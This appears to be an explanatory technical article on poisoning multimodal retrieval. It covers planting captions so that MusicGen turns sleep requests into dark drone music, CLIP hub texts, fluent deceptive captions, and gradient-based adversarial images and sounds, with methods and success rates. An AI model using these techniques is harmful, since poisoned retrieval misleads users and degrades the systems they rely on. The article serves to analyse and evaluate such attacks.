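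MusicGen also uses classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction with the text and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. This makes the output follow the text more closely, even when an attacker wrote the text.

MusicGen accepts a single text description, so the request and the captions presumably reach it as one passage that doesn't mark which words are the user's. In the worked example, the request is 15 words long and the five planted captions total 122. If the system retrieves all five, the attacker has written about eight times as many words as the user.

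### What the experiment found

Wen and colleagues sampled 50 kinds of ordinary request at random. For each kind, they prepared a request, an opposite target and five planted captions, 250 captions in all. They added these captions to MusicCaps and retrieved three, five or ten captions per request. They generated the clips with the smallest MusicGen model, which has 300 million parameters. They used CLAP to compare each clip with the text of the request and with the attacker's target category, and averaged the cosine similarities.

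| Captions retrieved (*k*) | Similarity to the target, clean → poisoned | Similarity to the request, clean → poisoned | Places taken by planted captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.28 | 147 of 150 (about 2.9 per request) |
| 5 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 227 of 250 (about 4.5 per request) |
| 10 | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 236 of 500 (about 4.7 per request) |

The counts in the last column are the reported precision multiplied by the total number of captions retrieved across the 50 requests. At *k* = 10, planted captions could have filled at most 250 of the 500 places. The system retrieved the planted captions almost every time, so at *k* = 3 the generator received hardly any genuine ones.

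At *k* = 10, similarity to the target rose by 0.20, as much as at *k* = 3 and *k* = 5, even though more than half of the retrieved captions were genuine and the genuine ones were probably longer than the planted ones. Attacks on question answering tend to weaken when genuine texts outnumber planted ones, because the genuine texts contain an answer that contradicts the attacker's. Music captions don't contradict each other in this way, which may explain the result. A generator can add a low drone to a piano piece without removing the piano. Alternatively, the planted captions may have come first in the prompt and had more influence there, but the paper doesn't describe the order.

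Wen and colleagues say that similarity to the target roughly doubled. This description fits *k* = 10 best, where similarity rose by 95%, compared with 80% at *k* = 5 and 71% at *k* = 3. The percentages differ only because, without an attack, clips were less similar to the target when the system retrieved more captions.

Similarity to the request fell by 0.05 (15%) at *k* = 3 and by 0.04 (13%) at *k* = 5, and rose by 0.01 at *k* = 10, although they describe it as largely unchanged, at around 0.30. They conclude from that description that the attack would be hard to detect by checking the output against the request. The conclusion may still be right, because retrieving ten captions instead of three lowered the score by 0.04 without an attack, so an operator who saw a fall of that size would have little reason to suspect one.

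It is harder to judge whether 0.48 is high. Copet and colleagues report an average CLAP score of 0.31 for the same small MusicGen on MusicCaps captions, close to the clean scores for the request here. Saijo and colleagues found an average of around 0.4 between real recordings and their captions, although for general sounds, not specifically music. The poisoned clips therefore matched the attacker's target about as well as real sounds match their captions.

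However, the target is the name of a style, while the request is a sentence about a purpose. CLAP learned from text that accompanies sounds, so it may score a style name higher than a sentence about shutting down one's mind, whatever the clip sounds like. The scores in the first row, 0.48 for the target and 0.28 for the request, therefore don't prove that the clips fit the target better. The comparison between clean and poisoned clips is more reliable because both are scored against the same text.

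The paper reports averages without error bars. Error bars matter more than usual here because MusicGen samples at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt produces a different clip each time. Some requests would have moved towards or away from the target by chance. A rise of 0.20 at all three values of *k* is unlikely to be chance, although the three tests share the same 50 requests and aren't independent. It's unclear whether the falls of 0.04 and 0.05 are real.

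### Can CLAP tell whether the attack did harm?

In this experiment, CLAP both selects the captions and scores the clips. Agostinelli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own system, MusicLM. It receives its instructions through an embedding model called MuLan, and they write that a score based on MuLan favours MusicLM.

The overlap is looser in *Mental Damage*, where CLAP both retrieves the captions and scores the music. MusicGen encodes its prompt with T5, and the attacker doesn't use CLAP to write the captions, so CLAP's double role has no obvious way to inflate similarity to the target. It is more likely to affect similarity to the request, because the system selects captions that CLAP places near the request, and music that follows those captions will tend to score as close to it too. A CLAP error in retrieval could therefore recur in scoring and look like good alignment.

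CLAP scores also agree only weakly with human judgement. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared them with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 texts matched general sounds, some recorded and some generated. The rank correlation was 0.28 for each of two widely used CLAP models, where 1 would mean that CLAP and the listeners ranked the pairs identically. Further training on 1,925 rated pairs raised the correlation to at most 0.46.

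*YuE* (2025) describes a song generator whose songs did well with listeners and had the highest score from CLaMP 3, a newer music-text model, but had a CLAP score of only 0.118. A suggested reason is that CLAP's training included little singing. That would matter less for MusicGen, which was trained mostly on instrumental music.

Averages over many clips appear more trustworthy than scores for single clips. Copet and colleagues had listeners rate, on a 100-point scale, how well the music matched its description.

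| Generator | Average CLAP score | Listeners' rating of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Riffusion | 0.19 | 74.2 |
| Mousai | 0.23 | 77.4 |
| MusicGen (smallest) | 0.31 | 81.1 |

The systems rank in the same order on CLAP score and listener ratings, and the 0.12 difference in CLAP score between Riffusion and MusicGen corresponds to nearly seven points in listener ratings. Since the attack raised similarity to the target by 0.20, people could probably hear its effect.

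But an audible difference isn't necessarily harmful. The attack depends on sleep music and dark drone music sounding alike, and CLAP responds to sound. A clip with long low tones and no rhythm could score well for "ritualistic dark drone ambient" and still help someone fall asleep. Some of the planted captions describe a soft low end, a gentle layer or restrained dynamics, which would suit a sleep playlist.

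Wen and colleagues take the music's steady similarity to the request as a sign that the attack is hard to notice, but it could also mean that the music still did much of what the user wanted. No one listened to the clips as part of the experiment, which did not measure effects on mood, concentration or sleep.

CLAP may also miss some of the details that would make a drone unsettling. Researchers disagree about this, according to *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026). One earlier project used CLAP to set audio effects from written instructions, assuming that its embeddings hold fine acoustic detail, while researchers on another argued that the embeddings fail to quantify noise or reverberation. If the second view is right, a CLAP score can't be used to confirm that a clip has the "hollow reverberant space" described in its payload.

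Cheng and Lerch found similar results for combinations of instruments. Given a real recording, the four models they tested preferred the correct caption to the swapped one between 43% and 52% of the time on average, which is close to chance. Such a model's score can indicate the general character of a clip, but not reliably which instrument carries the melody and which has the distorted sound.

A listening test would settle more. Agostinelli and colleagues collected 1,200 ratings by playing people two clips and asking which fitted a caption better. Researchers could use the same method to compare clean and poisoned clips for one request, asking listeners which they would rather fall asleep to. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* describes automatic alternatives, including a predictor trained on expert ratings and a set of questions about individual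 musical attributes. Such questions could establish whether a clip contains percussion, for example, but whether it is menacing still depends on the listener.

### Which parts of the method did the work?

Wen and colleagues explain why they use an anchor, a compatible target and a payload made of sound descriptions, but they test only complete captions. They write that the two-part structure makes it easy to compare payload designs in their experiments, such as a plain label against a description of sound. Neither version of the paper reports that comparison, or any results for captions without an anchor or with an incompatible target such as rock.

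Descriptions of sound may not steer MusicGen better than labels do. *Integrating Text-to-Music Models with Language Models* (2024) calls the descriptions in MusicGen's training data brief and not technical. Copet and colleagues report that this data also included genres, tempos and tags, which they sometimes merged with the descriptions. MusicGen may therefore have been trained on more text like "horror soundtrack" than like "slow phase drift between layers". If labels steer much better, an operator could weaken the attack by filtering them out, but this wouldn't help if descriptions work just as well, because the attacker could use those instead.

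The importance of the anchor is also unclear. Wen and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.6 to produce captions that only describe sound, with no words for mood, genre or purpose. The word "sleep" in the example captions breaks this rule, but following it strictly would remove the anchor the design depends on. They say that Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rationale for the shared sound and then refined the captions, but they don't explain how the anchors got in. Someone reproducing the attack from the printed instructions might get a different kind of caption.

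Anchors may matter less than the design implies. In the worked example, one caption in five lacks an anchor. If that were true for every request, 50 of the 250 planted captions would lack one. The system missed only 23 of the 250 at *k* = 5, so it would have retrieved at least 27 of those 50 without an anchor. One example can't establish how common these captions were, but reporting retrieval separately for captions with and without an anchor would show how much anchors matter.

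It is also unclear how well the captions work for requests the attacker hasn't seen. The captions in the worked example reuse the user's words, and Wen and colleagues tested each set of captions on the request it was prepared for. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's terms, this is the easiest case, in which the attacker knows the exact request. A caption that mentions sleep would probably also rank well for other requests about sleep, but the near-perfect retrieval in the experiment may not carry over to users who phrase things differently. A larger database would also make the planted captions harder to retrieve, since they compete with only 5,521 genuine captions in MusicCaps.

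The choice of generator may also matter. MusicGen dates from 2023 and was trained on short descriptions, so a prompt with ten captions is unlike its training data. Wen and colleagues also discuss systems in which a language model uses the retrieved captions to rewrite the request, but they appear not to have tested one. The language model might drop details that don't suit the request, or turn the payload into a fluent and more effective prompt.

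They don't test any defences either, but they recommend that operators treat captions as part of the system they have to secure, with stricter checks before adding entries to the database and further checks during retrieval.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of *Mental Damage*, a reply to it, or another attack that plants captions for CLAP to retrieve. In the most similar audio experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted an altered recording in AudioCaps, and search systems then retrieved it for many unrelated text queries.

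## How can a text match images or sounds it does not describe?

Most of the planted captions in the sleep-music example shared a purpose and several words with the request, which explains why the system retrieved them. But a text can also score highly against unrelated images or sounds. In one experiment described below, a string of 23 word fragments scored higher against photographs of skateboarders, a cat and a kitchen than the captions people had written for those photographs.

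That string matched pictures of almost anything because of where its embedding lay in the space. Other texts match only one image or recording, but score higher against it than its true caption does. These texts are fluent sentences with a few wrong words, and they work because encoders are only weakly sensitive to how words are combined.

### Hubs

Researchers identify hubs as items with a very high *k*-occurrence, which *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) defines as the number of points that have an item among their *k* nearest neighbours.

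Zhang and colleagues searched 5,000 images with 25,000 captions, so each image would come first for five captions if the results were spread evenly. The ordinary image that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions, about 20 times its even share. Antihubs are the opposite extreme, items that no search returns. Hubs caused problems long before anyone used them for attacks. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes software for measuring and reducing hubs, mentions odd music recommendations as one effect.

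Hubs become more pronounced in higher dimensions. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) measures this by the skewness of the *k*-occurrences, which is 0 when the counts are symmetrical and rises when a few items have very high counts. For random points from a normal distribution, skewness went from −0.10 to 2.32 to 11.62 as the number of dimensions increased. *GICDM* (2026) reports that the share of antihubs also grows.

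The usual explanation is that some points lie closer than others to the average of the data. According to *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018), the points closest to the average tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Scaling the random points to length 1 removed most of the effect, and skewness stayed between 0.05 and 0.37. The average of those points was at the origin, so scaling put them all at the same distance from it.

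Systems also scale CLIP's embeddings to length 1 before comparing them, but this doesn't protect them in the same way. Liang and colleagues found that each medium's embeddings occupy a narrow region of the sphere, so their average lies well away from the origin. Some points on the sphere are therefore much closer to that average than others.

### Why the centroid matches so much

Suppose an attacker wants an item that scores as highly as possible, on average, against *n* requests. Let *u*₁ to *u*ₙ be the embeddings of the requests, all of length 1, and let *ū* be their centroid:

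$$\bar u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i$$

For any item whose embedding *v* has length 1, the average cosine with the requests is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v\cdot u_i=v\cdot\bar u=\|\bar u\|\cos(v,\bar u)$$

The requests determine the length ‖*ū*‖, so the attacker can only change the cosine on the right. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *v* points in the same direction as the centroid. The average cosine between *v* and the requests is then at its highest possible value, ‖*ū*‖, the length of the centroid.

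This length depends on how similar the requests are to one another. Its square is the average over all pairs of requests, including each request paired with itself:

$$\|\bar u\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_i\cdot u_j=\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r$$

In the double sum, *n* of the *n*² terms pair an embedding with itself and equal 1. The others average *r*, the mean cosine between two different requests. With many requests, 1/*n* is close to 0, so the length is about √*r*.

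If requests have an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, their average cosine with the centroid is about 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The square root of any number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so the requests are closer on average to the centroid than to one another. Each request has a part it shares with the rest and a part of its own. When two requests are compared, the individual parts of both lower the cosine. In the centroid, the individual parts cancel out almost entirely, so only the request's own part lowers its cosine with the centroid.

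An attacker doesn't need to know every request to find this direction. The centroid of *m* sample requests has an average cosine with new requests of about:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)r}}$$

This assumes that the sample and the new requests come from the same population. If *r* is 0.219, one sample request gives 0.22, ten give 0.40, a hundred give 0.46, and an unlimited number would give only 0.47.

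The value of 0.219 is one of several average cosines that Zhang and colleagues measured in ImageBind, a model that embeds six media in one space.

| Comparison in ImageBind | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| An image with texts in general | 0.014 |
| A text with other texts | 0.219 |
| An image with other images | 0.292 |
| An image with its own caption | 0.311 |
| The centroid of the texts with the texts | 0.454 |

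The formula gives √0.219, or about 0.47, for the last row, close to the measured 0.454. The small difference may come from sampling, since Zhang and colleagues describe 0.219 as the similarity between a random text and all the others.

An image whose embedding points in the same direction as the text centroid would therefore have an average cosine of 0.454 with text requests, while correct images average only 0.311. It would outrank the correct image for many requests without resembling what any of them describe, though not for all, because individual scores vary and some correct pairs score well above 0.311. No ordinary image has an embedding in that direction, since images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, but Zhang and colleagues altered images until their average cosine with the requests reached 0.392.

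A hub has less of an advantage within a single medium. The centroid of the images should have an average cosine of about √0.292, or 0.54, with other images, but unrelated images already average 0.292 with each other, and close matches presumably score much higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why their attack ranked first less often in image-to-image searches. The same reasoning applies to a music system that compares requests with captions, because both are text.

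### Turning the centroid into words

An attacker can change an image gradually until its embedding approaches the centroid. Text is harder because words can't be changed gradually, and most directions in the space don't correspond to any sentence. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) describes a way to find a text whose embedding lies close to those of images in general.

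They first averaged the scaled embeddings of 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about five captions each. To turn this average into text, they trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, then gave it the average in place of a caption's embedding. The model produced 4,096 candidates in under a minute, and they kept the one with the highest average similarity to the photographs.

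They then refined the wording with a search program. At each step, the program picks a random position in the text and tries every token (a word or word fragment) in the encoder's vocabulary there. It keeps up to 20 of the best versions and continues until no single replacement raises the average similarity. For CLIP ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version of CLIP, the search made 382 replacements and took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

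The text became less readable. Early versions mentioned a colour photo from the 2010s and a backpack. The final version begins "today color photo" and continues with fragments such as "dishstaged", "croc" and "gely". The hub texts printed for two other encoders also contain "photo" or "photographer". Deguchi and colleagues attribute this to how often such words probably appear in the training data.

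The search needs only the encoder's output embeddings, not its parameters. But it tries the whole vocabulary at every step, which takes so many calls that it better suits an attacker who has a copy of the encoder than one who must query someone else's.

A plot of the embeddings shows the hub text moving away from ordinary captions and towards the centre of the images, though it probably stopped far short. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between images in CLIP, which implies that the average cosine between any single embedding and the images is at most about √0.47, or 0.69. The hub text reached 0.34 on test images. Human captions reached only 0.30, so the hub text could beat them without getting close to the centre.

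### Hub texts against human captions

Deguchi and colleagues report these similarities as CLIPScore, a measure of how well a caption fits an image. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and counts negative values as 0. They searched for a separate hub text for each of ten encoders and compared each one with human captions on two sets of images. One set came from MSCOCO, which also supplied the images used in the search, and the other came from nocaps.

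| Encoder | MSCOCO: human | MSCOCO: hub text | nocaps: human | nocaps: hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | **0.842** | 0.758 | **0.814** |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | **0.649** | **0.623** | 0.622 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 0.654 | **0.701** | 0.631 | **0.663** |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | **0.782** | **0.740** | 0.729 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | **0.825** | **0.759** | 0.716 |
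| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | **0.747** | **0.714** | 0.680 |
| DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | **0.814** | 0.712 | **0.737** |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | **0.974** | 0.837 | **0.841** |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | **1.023** | **0.841** | 0.814 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | **0.643** | 0.623 | **0.628** |

On MSCOCO, the hub text had a higher average than human captions for all ten encoders, although the difference was only about 0.01 for two of them. On nocaps, human captions had the higher average for five of the ten. The search had tuned each text to the average of MSCOCO photographs, and a different collection has a different average. The size of the hub text's lead on MSCOCO didn't predict the result on nocaps. Its lead on MSCOCO was largest for DFN5B-378, but human captions had the higher average for that encoder on nocaps.

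The wider search also helped. An earlier method by the same researchers, which works on a single version of the text and replaces its tokens from left to right, reached 0.732 on MSCOCO for CLIP ViT-B/32, below the human captions.

### What one hub text does to a search

To test retrieval, Deguchi and colleagues added the hub text to a database of captions and searched it with images. They scored the results with NDCG, which is higher when correct results are nearer the top. NDCG at top 1 is the percentage of searches whose first result is correct.

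| Encoder | MSCOCO, top 1: clean → one hub text | Flickr30k, top 1: clean → one hub text | MSCOCO, recall at 1,000: clean → 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.5 → 44.2 | 78.0 → 70.0 | 99.0 → 52.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 57.0 → 52.4 | 87.6 → 76.5 | 99.3 → 52.9 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7 → 59.7 | 91.4 → 88.6 | 99.6 → 54.5 |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 70.4 → 41.1 | 92.2 → 63.4 | 99.7 → 24.2 |
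| AltCLIP | 57.9 → 50.4 | 85.5 → 69.6 | 99.5 → 49.3 |

A single hub text made the first result wrong in an extra 6.3% of MSCOCO searches with CLIP ViT-B/32, and in an extra 29.3% with DFN5B-378. DFN5B-378 was the most accurate of the five encoders on clean data, so high accuracy did not prevent the errors. Adding a randomly chosen caption instead had no effect on the first result, even with 1,000 copies, so the errors were not caused by the size of the database.

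The damage lower down the list was smaller because one text can take only one place. NDCG over the top ten fell from 44.3 to 42.8 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 63.1 to 55.6 for DFN5B-378. A generator that receives ten captions would usually still get most of the genuine ones.

Inserting 1,000 copies of the hub text pushes every correct caption that scores below it out of the top 1,000. Recall then equals the share of correct captions that score above the hub text. This was 52.2% for CLIP ViT-B/32, so the hub text outscored about 48% of the correct captions. It displaced correct captions from first place far less often, because each image has about five correct captions and the hub text must outscore the best of them.

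This figure conflicts with another result in the paper. When Deguchi and colleagues compared scores image by image, the hub text scored higher than the human caption for 78.6% of MSCOCO images with the same encoder. The two results are closer for DFN5B-378 (76% against 90.0%) and nearly equal for AltCLIP. They don't discuss the discrepancy, which may reflect differences in how the two tests prepared the text or images. The lower figures are safer to use for retrieval.

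They also found a hub text for SigLIP 2, a newer encoder trained with a different loss. One copy of the text lowered SigLIP 2's top-1 score on MSCOCO from 69.4 to 54.2, so the weakness isn't specific to CLIP's loss.

In all of these searches, the query was an image and the database held text. Of the systems described earlier, only those that answer questions about pictures work this way, and only if they compare the user's picture with stored texts. The searches don't show that the attack works on typed requests. A text whose embedding has moved away from other texts and towards images may even match typed requests less well than an ordinary caption would.

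An attacker could apply the method to typed requests by averaging their embeddings instead. The text would then be on the same side of the modality gap as the requests and could probably get much closer to their centroid, but genuine captions would score higher too. In text search, Ben-Tov and Sharif needed a relatively large number of passages to reach all queries, which suggests that one hub text wouldn't be enough.

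### Fluent captions that outscore the true one

In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) give a language model the true caption of an image, video or sound and ask for a slightly changed version that contradicts it but gets a higher similarity score from the encoder. In one example, a caption about "reaching for the keys" became one about "accidentally typing an email", and its cosine similarity with the image rose from 0.34 to 0.37.

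Their benchmark, MAC (Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality), counts a caption as successful only if it meets four criteria. The success rate over *M* items is:

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i^{c}\,s_i^{u}\,s_i^{d}\,s_i^{a}$$

Each *s* is 1 if the caption for item *i* meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the product 0.

- *s*ᶜ requires the encoder to score the new caption above the original one.
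- *s*ᵘ requires three language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another to agree that the new caption doesn't follow from the original. This excludes paraphrases.
- *s*ᵈ requires the number of changed words to be less than half the average length of a caption in the collection.
- *s*ᵃ requires the caption to follow the instructions, which forbid shortcuts such as adding "not" or "without".

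Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, generated up to four candidates per item, and the program chose one that met all four criteria if there was one. Ahn and colleagues then trained the model on its own successful outputs. They generated 64 candidates for each caption in a training set, kept those that worked, and selected a varied set from them so that the model wouldn't repeat the same few tricks.

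In each cell of the results below, the first figure is the percentage of captions that outscored the original, and the second is the percentage that met all four criteria.

| Method | Images (CLIP) | Video (LanguageBind) | Sound (LanguageBind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no training | 28.5 / 6.9 | 32.2 / 7.7 | 28.7 / 10.5 |
| Best of four, no training | 37.3 / 19.2 | 42.4 / 24.8 | 42.6 / 29.0 |
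| Best of four, after training | 47.9 / 42.1 | 53.5 / 45.6 | 60.3 / 52.9 |

The sound results come from AudioCaps, so they concern general sounds and not music. More than half of the captions for sounds succeeded, a higher rate than for images, but this doesn't show that sound is easier to mismatch, because the encoder and the data both differ. A Hugging Face summary of *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* lists CLAP among the encoders the paper evaluates, but the main sound results are for LanguageBind, which binds several media to text. Those results don't measure CLAP, though they suggest it may have a similar weakness, particularly as Cheng and Lerch found that music-text encoders barely respond when two instruments exchange properties.

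Ahn and colleagues also tested CompA, an earlier method for writing misleading audio captions, on the items it could handle. Its captions outscored the original 49.4% of the time, but only 5.8% met all four criteria. Reporting only the first figure would make the two methods look much closer than they are.

One criterion is that the new caption must not follow from the original, but such a caption can still be true, for instance if it mentions a dog that is in the picture but not in the original caption. The encoder would then be right to score it higher. To check for this, five people judged 50 of the video captions. Their judgements agreed well with the language models' even when they could see the video (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check did not cover sounds, where the original captions may leave out more.

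The attack needs the encoder's output but not its parameters, and some captions chosen for one encoder also work against others. Of the captions chosen for CLIP, 42.1% succeeded against CLIP, 29.4% against SigLIP, 25.4% against NegCLIP (a version of CLIP trained to notice word order) and 19.8% against BLIP. This means 30% to 53% fewer captions succeeded against the other three encoders than against CLIP.

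### Unreadable text for every image, fluent text for one

MAC's image test and the hub-text experiment both include the LAION ViT-H/14 version of CLIP, so the fluent captions and the hub text can be compared on the same encoder. On MSCOCO, the hub text beat the human caption for 65.9% of images, while the fluent captions beat it for 47.9%. This difference isn't surprising, because the fluent captions had to stay close to the original wording and meet other criteria. On nocaps, the hub text's share fell to 35.4%. Fluent captions don't have this problem, because the language model writes a new one for each item.

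A hub text takes hours to compute, but the attacker only has to do this once and does not need to know which images people will submit. A fluent caption takes four short attempts, but the attacker must know the item and start from a true caption. That would be realistic for a famous building or a product photograph, which many users are likely to submit in nearly the same form, but much less so for a private snapshot.

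Hub texts and fluent captions differ even more in what they give the generator. A hub text contains no useful information for the generator, so on its own it can waste a place in the results or displace a useful caption, but it can't steer an answer. An attacker could add a false statement, but the extra words would move the embedding, and Deguchi and colleagues didn't test this. A fluent caption already contains the false statement, so the same words can meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. However, the false statement has to be a small change from the truth, because the attacker can change only a few words of the caption.

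The unreadable text is also easier to notice than a fluent caption, at least for a person. The caption's wording would not look wrong to someone who hadn't seen the picture or heard the recording. Deguchi and colleagues acknowledge that other encoders or language models could detect the unreadable text, and hub detectors check for its unusual closeness to unrelated queries.

Neither experiment included a generator, and MAC didn't search a database. It compared each new caption with one original, but a planted caption would also have to score higher than the item's other captions and those of similar items. Both methods depend on a database that stores text. If a system searches images or recordings directly, as several of the audio generators do, an attacker has to alter the image or the sound instead.

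## How can an altered image or sound match text it does not fit?

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can raise or lower each one slightly. No single change is visible, but thousands of them together can move the image's embedding a long way. A picture of a dog can then score highly as a match for the text "a classical concert" while still looking like a dog.

Words can't be changed this gradually, so text is usually harder to optimise. But *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that a few well-chosen tokens gave near-perfect recall when OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked texts for image queries.

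### How small changes add up

Let *x* be the original image or sound, δ the perturbation and *y* the text that the attacker wants to match. With *f* as the encoder for images or sounds and *g* as the text encoder, the attacker solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

The bound ε limits how much each number can change. For images, a common choice is 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

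An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the cosine changes as each number rises. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient for the *i*-th number, a small perturbation changes the cosine by about:

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The perturbation reaches the upper limit when it moves every number by the full ε in the direction that improves the match. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, so tiny effects can add up to a large one.

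This estimate holds only close to the original image, because the gradient changes as the image does. Attackers therefore use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps. At each step, the program calculates the gradient, moves every number slightly in the helpful direction, and resets any number that has passed its limit to that limit. With a limit of 16, a colour value that started at 100 must stay between 84 and 116, so a step that takes it to 118 ends at 116. The same procedure works for sound, where the numbers are points on the waveform or cells in a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is over time.

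### One altered input, one target

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* to make an image or sound match any text they chose. They call the result an adversarial illusion. In their main image test, they paired 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, with random labels and altered each photograph to match its new label. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extends a version of CLIP to sound.

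| Image and label | ImageBind: cosine | ImageBind: label ranked first | AudioCLIP: cosine | AudioCLIP: label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, unaltered image | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Random label, unaltered image | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Random label, limit of 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Random label, limit of 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Random label, limit of 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

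Changing each colour value by at most 1 made the wrong label fit about twice as well as a correct label normally does. This is possible because the cosines of correct pairs are low, far below the maximum.

Sounds were also vulnerable. On AudioCaps, with a limit of 0.05, the attacker's caption ranked first for 99% of altered sounds in both encoders. In ImageBind, the average cosine between altered sounds and the attacker's captions was 0.86, compared with 0.21 for real recordings and their own captions. This test used sounds to search for captions, whereas a planted recording would have to outrank other recordings when someone types a request. A cosine of 0.86 would probably be high enough for that too.

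For sound, ImageBind takes spectrograms as input, and the attack appears to alter the spectrogram directly. Someone uploading a file would have to turn the altered spectrogram back into audio without losing the effect. The AudioCLIP attack avoids this problem because it alters the waveform.

The illusions also worked on models that generate from embeddings. BindDiffusion produces an image from an ImageBind embedding. When it was given the altered photographs, a separate classifier assigned 64% of the generated pictures to the attacker's label. When it was given unaltered photographs, the classifier recognised the correct subject in only 42% of the generated pictures. The perturbation changed ImageBind's embeddings but had little effect on the classifier, which still recognised the original subject in 77% of the altered photographs, down from 85% before the attack.

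In a test of text generation, the researchers altered thermal images to match "A criminal with a gun", and PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings, described them. GPT-4o judged 68% of the descriptions unsafe, against none for the unaltered images. (The paper's text gives 64%, but its table and the conference slides by Zhang, Jha and colleagues both give 68%.)

BindDiffusion and PandaGPT both receive the embedding the attacker manipulated, whereas Re-AudioLDM searches with CLAP but gives its generator features from AudioMAE. A perturbation calculated for CLAP might have little effect on those features. An attacker could then choose a recording for its effect on the output and use the perturbation only to get it retrieved. The illusion experiments don't test this combination.

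### When the user changes the wording

An image or sound altered to match one phrase can fail when the user chooses a different phrase. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image altered to match "A photo of an elephant", which ranked first for that phrase but much lower for "A walking elephant". The image's embedding also lay far from those of ordinary images, so simple outlier detectors could find it.

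Their method, Proxy Targeted Attack, addresses both problems by using several sample texts and several genuine images of the same subject. It minimises:

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(y_j)\big)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_i)\big\|$$

The first part falls as the altered image gets closer to the *N* sample texts *y*ⱼ. The second part, weighted by α, falls as it gets closer to the *M* genuine images *x*ᵢ. The limit on the perturbation still applies. In the retrieval tests, the attacker had 50 texts and 20 images and knew only keywords from the users' queries, such as "boat" or "person".

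The results below are for MSCOCO with a limit of 8/255. They show the percentage of unseen queries for which an altered image ranked first.

| Encoder | One target text | Several sample texts | One target text, after outlier detection | Several texts and images, after outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 20.3 | 71.3 | 10.4 | 50.1 |
| LanguageBind | 29.4 | 87.1 | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| One-PEACE | 9.6 | 30.7 | 9.6 | 28.1 |

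For the new method, the two columns describe different altered images, because Zhifang Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 when there was no detector and to 0.4 when there was one. An attacker has to choose one setting before knowing whether the operator uses a detector.

They also derived a limit on how well an attacker can satisfy both aims. If a detector allows an average squared distance of at most β from genuine images, the smallest possible average squared distance from the target texts is:

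$$\Big(\max\big\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\big\}\Big)^2+\sigma_T$$

Here ‖Δ‖ is the modality gap, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and σ_S and σ_T are the spreads of the image and text embeddings. A wider gap or a stricter detector keeps the altered image further from the texts. The gap also lowers the scores of genuine matches, which makes them easy to beat, but an altered image that crosses the gap to beat them stands out among other images.

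Sample texts made an even larger difference for sound. In a test on XmediaNet, a collection of labelled media, with alterations limited to 0.01, sounds altered towards one target ranked first for 0.3% of queries, compared with 65.3% for those made with several samples. When the researchers replaced up to 10% of the tokens in a text, the new method reached only 24.3%. The comparison isn't exact because the text test used MSCOCO, but the difference fits the expectation that sounds are easier to optimise than words.

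### One image for thousands of requests

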